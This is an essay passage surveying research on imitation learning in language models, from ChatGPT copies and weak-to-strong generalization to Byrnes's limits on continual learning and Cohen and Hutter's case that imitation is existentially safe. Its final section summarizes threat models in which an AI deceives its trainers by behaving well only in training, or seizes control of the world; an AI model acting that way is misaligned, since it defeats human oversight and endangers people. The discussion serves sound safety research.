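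The model knew nearly all the individual facts, so when it failed, it usually hadn't combined two facts it knew. Writing out the intermediate step splits a question that no expert can answer into two, each of which some expert can answer. Abreu and colleagues add that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, which may matter most for whether imitation can far outperform people.

### Copies of ChatGPT

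In 2023, several groups reported that cheap copies of ChatGPT were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* by training smaller models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it from conversations that users had shared online. The demonstrator, ChatGPT, was itself a language model. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 requests without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

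But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and mathematics, the copies did no better than before, and sometimes did worse. The table shows results for a model with 13 billion parameters. The first column gives its accuracy on factual questions, and the second gives the overlap between its news summaries and reference summaries.

| Model | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 20 | 27.3 |
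| After imitating ChatGPT broadly | 15 | 30.7 |
| After imitating ChatGPT on similar tasks | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

The crowd workers seem to have rewarded style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, the fully trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. Training raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. The copy had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and crowd workers who weren't experts could easily miss its mistakes. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a model on answers that depend on knowledge it lacks may teach it to guess.

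Imitation on a narrow task worked much better. Training on about 6,000 examples in the style of the factual test closed 7 of the 11 points between the original model and ChatGPT. Later work has concentrated on producing better examples for particular tasks. In one experiment in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained student models for a multiple-choice test on 4,000 to 84,000 generated examples. The number of examples affected the results, and so did the method used to generate them. The full method, which included a critic, consistently produced better students than simpler versions did.

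### Learning from a weaker model

In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried the opposite arrangement, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. They wanted an analogy for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
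2. Train a large model on the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes. This is the student.
3. Train the same large model on correct answers instead, to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has closed half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also get 60% and close none of the gap.

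*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that student models consistently outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the performance gap between itself and its supervisor, a model at the level of GPT-2. When the training also reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), adds that the student was right even on hard problems where the small model had failed. No single change to the training was best for every task, because other changes worked better for chess puzzles and for predicting human ratings.

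The student had information that its supervisor lacked. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from its original training text, so the supervisor's labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. Other imitators have also used outside information to correct systematic errors. The student outperformed its demonstrator on a standard that both were trained for, but the demonstrator was a much smaller model, not a person.

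Theorists have since studied when this works. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites proofs from 2025 that it can happen even in very simple networks. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a gap to the ceiling has persisted and describes two explanations. One is that students inherit their supervisor's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct these. The other is that weak labels may contain no information about parts of the task that the supervisor can't represent. The paper also describes theoretical work that relates the gain to how badly the student fits the weak labels, since a student that fitted every label perfectly would reproduce the supervisor.

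For example, suppose the supervisor labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative and gets 10% of them wrong at random. A student that understands language can find the pattern that fits the other 90%. If the supervisor's errors instead come from taking every sarcastic review literally, they also follow a pattern, and the student may learn it.

### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that next-word prediction is not limited to human ability, because predicting what a person will write can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. A person can write a line by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them, but a model given only the product, 8,633, has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. No existing computer could factor the product if the primes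 were large enough.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to produce. Scientists learn the result of an experiment by running it, whereas a model has to predict the result from the description of the method. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make, because the model has to predict which mistake a particular writer will make.

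*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with two small models, GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, on ordinary web text. People were worse at guessing the next token and at assigning probabilities to it, although neither model could write a competent report. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have done better partly because they store more general knowledge, and that good prediction doesn't rule out poor planning.

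Yudkowsky's examples show that perfect prediction would require more than human ability, but not how close a trained model will come to it. One reply compares the task to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in a practically unbreakable code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, yet a player who ignores it still wins a third of the games. A language model can likewise predict most text well without ever factoring a large number.

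Predicting well is also different from answering well. A model that can detect that a writer is about to make a mistake assigns that mistake a high probability, so sampling from the model reproduces it. When sampled this way, even a perfect predictor only matches the people it predicts. Its extra ability shows when a user asks for something else. For example, if the training text includes chess games that name the winner first, a user can write that White wins and then ask for White's moves.

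### Imitating months of learning

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation is limited by the way people acquire new knowledge. A large group of brilliant people sealed in a building for a century would develop new sciences without new books from outside. They would do this by learning, which changes their brains. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and only its input text changes.

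Suppose a transformer is trained on recordings of a reinforcement learner improving at an Atari game over a million steps, with the learner's weights adjusted at each step. The transformer may learn to play as the learner did at any point in the recordings. To keep improving past the end of the recordings, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what the learner achieves by changing its weights over millions more steps.

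Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate a learner, because it could consider every possible program, including the learner's own algorithm. A transformer of practical size can represent far fewer programs. It may imitate a person well as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, but Byrnes doubts that it could imitate that person spending years building a field that is absent from the training text.

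Byrnes often suggests an experiment that would test part of this, but nobody has run it. Researchers would train a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then give the model several textbooks on the subject to read, without changing its weights. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

The prediction rests on a limit to how many successive steps of thought a network can perform before it produces a token. A network with 100 layers can perform about 100. A reader new to matrices needs to understand them before eigenvectors, and Byrnes doubts that 100 steps are enough to get through all the concepts that a typical sentence in the book depends on.

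A critic replied that the model can write notes. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so 1,000 tokens of notes allow up to 100,000 successive steps. Byrnes answered that the notes only add to the textbook, which the model has to make sense of from scratch for each new token. The critic thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. They disagree about whether any explanation of eigenvectors could be clear enough for those layers to use that way.

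Byrnes also reported that language models fell back on familiar concepts when the work was new enough. Models have improved quickly since that essay appeared in March 2026. The leading models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their successes and failures are not good evidence about imitation alone.

Levoso objects that the language models Byrnes describes are bad at imitating people, and that this is no reason to think imitation learning itself is limited. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. This is true of an ideal imitator, and Byrnes agrees. The remaining disagreement is about what a realistic network can do. Another commenter suggested that a network that carries more information from one step to the next might not have the same limit.

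Some researchers have tried to teach a network the learning process itself by training it on records of other programs learning. In one study, the imitator improved faster than the learner it had copied. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, then beating the same opponent yourself in two. The viewer has learned how to beat that opponent, which is different from learning how to learn. A better test would be to end the recordings well before the learner had mastered the game and check whether the imitator continued to improve.

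In an earlier online exchange, Byrnes had proposed such a test with AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing itself:

1. Train AlphaZero from scratch until its rating reaches 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop.
2. Train a transformer on records of AlphaZero's whole development up to that point.
3. Without changing the transformer's weights any further, have it continue the improvement, and see whether it reaches 3500.

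Byrnes was confident that the transformer would fail. The other participant expected a future imitator to succeed if it could use the same chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero would have. A success would be easy to recognize, because a lead of 1,000 rating points gives an expected score of 99.7% by the usual formula. To succeed, the transformer would need to have learned how to improve, since every demonstration would have come from a much weaker player. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a different network or more training might have succeeded.

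A third participant described how a language model could write out chess or Go positions, look ahead and improve its estimates. Because this version also updates the model's weights as it plays, it is itself a learning algorithm and does not test whether fixed weights can imitate one.

Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's arguments are compatible. Next-word prediction may reward abilities that no person has, while a network with fixed weights still can't do what a person does in a year of study.

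### Is a close copy of people safe?

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be such a poor imitation that it would be easy to tell apart from a person. They contrast such imitators with reinforcement learners and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

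They reply to six objections. Some of the people who raised them considered the scenarios only possible, not likely.

- **Attention.** Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that accurate prediction requires some part of the system to choose what to think about, and that this part might seize control of the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected the computation around it, so it would have no reason to model their effects on the outside world.
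- **Intelligent senders.** Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might suspect that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and might copy harmful "mistakes" that they insert at a chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from the world that the beings would have to simulate.
- **Optimality.** David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal in the best way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the system has to explain all of its data, and that no person has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world first.
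- **Stories.** Gwern Branwen imagined a system that takes its own recent actions for the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe such a takeover but can't write a plan that would work.
- **Planning.** Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate people planning must itself be able to plan, and the worry is that this ability could serve other ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that calculating a plan does not carry it out, and that the system would be simulating human planning, with its ordinary limits.
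- **Deception.** Evan Hubinger and co-workers described a system that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that a part of the network that merely approves accurate imitations does no useful work, so training should gradually replace it.

The reply about optimality seems strong, because an imitator is trained to tell human behaviour from other behaviour. The reply about deception is weaker, because it depends partly on how the network is built, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it is not conclusive.

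All six objections describe ways a system could fail to imitate people. A system that outperforms people raises another difficulty, because its better performance distinguishes it from them. Some differences are harmless, such as making fewer random spelling mistakes than the writers of the training text, which brings a model no closer to taking over the world.

Combining specialities is more of a concern. A model with expert knowledge of virology, computer security and finance has abilities that no single person has had, so the fact that no person has ever gained control of humanity is weaker evidence about what the model could do. The claim that few people would accept extinction is less affected, since it concerns what people want. But a model that copies a large population exactly also imitates its most dangerous members at whatever rate they appear in the data, and with a billion users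 it has many chances to do so.

Imitation can pass on restraint as well as skill. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT produced less toxic text than they had before that training, because they had learned to decline some requests. This is modest evidence for Cohen and Hutter's general point, although avoiding toxic text is far easier than never misusing a great deal of power.

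The argument also doesn't cover other kinds of learning that developers add so that a system can outperform its demonstrators. If Byrnes is right, a pure imitator can't do years of original research, so developers who want a system that can will have to add some other way of learning. Suppose an agent learns to play Pac-Man from people who always spare the ghosts, and its developers then train it to raise its score. The agent will soon start eating the ghosts, because they are worth points.
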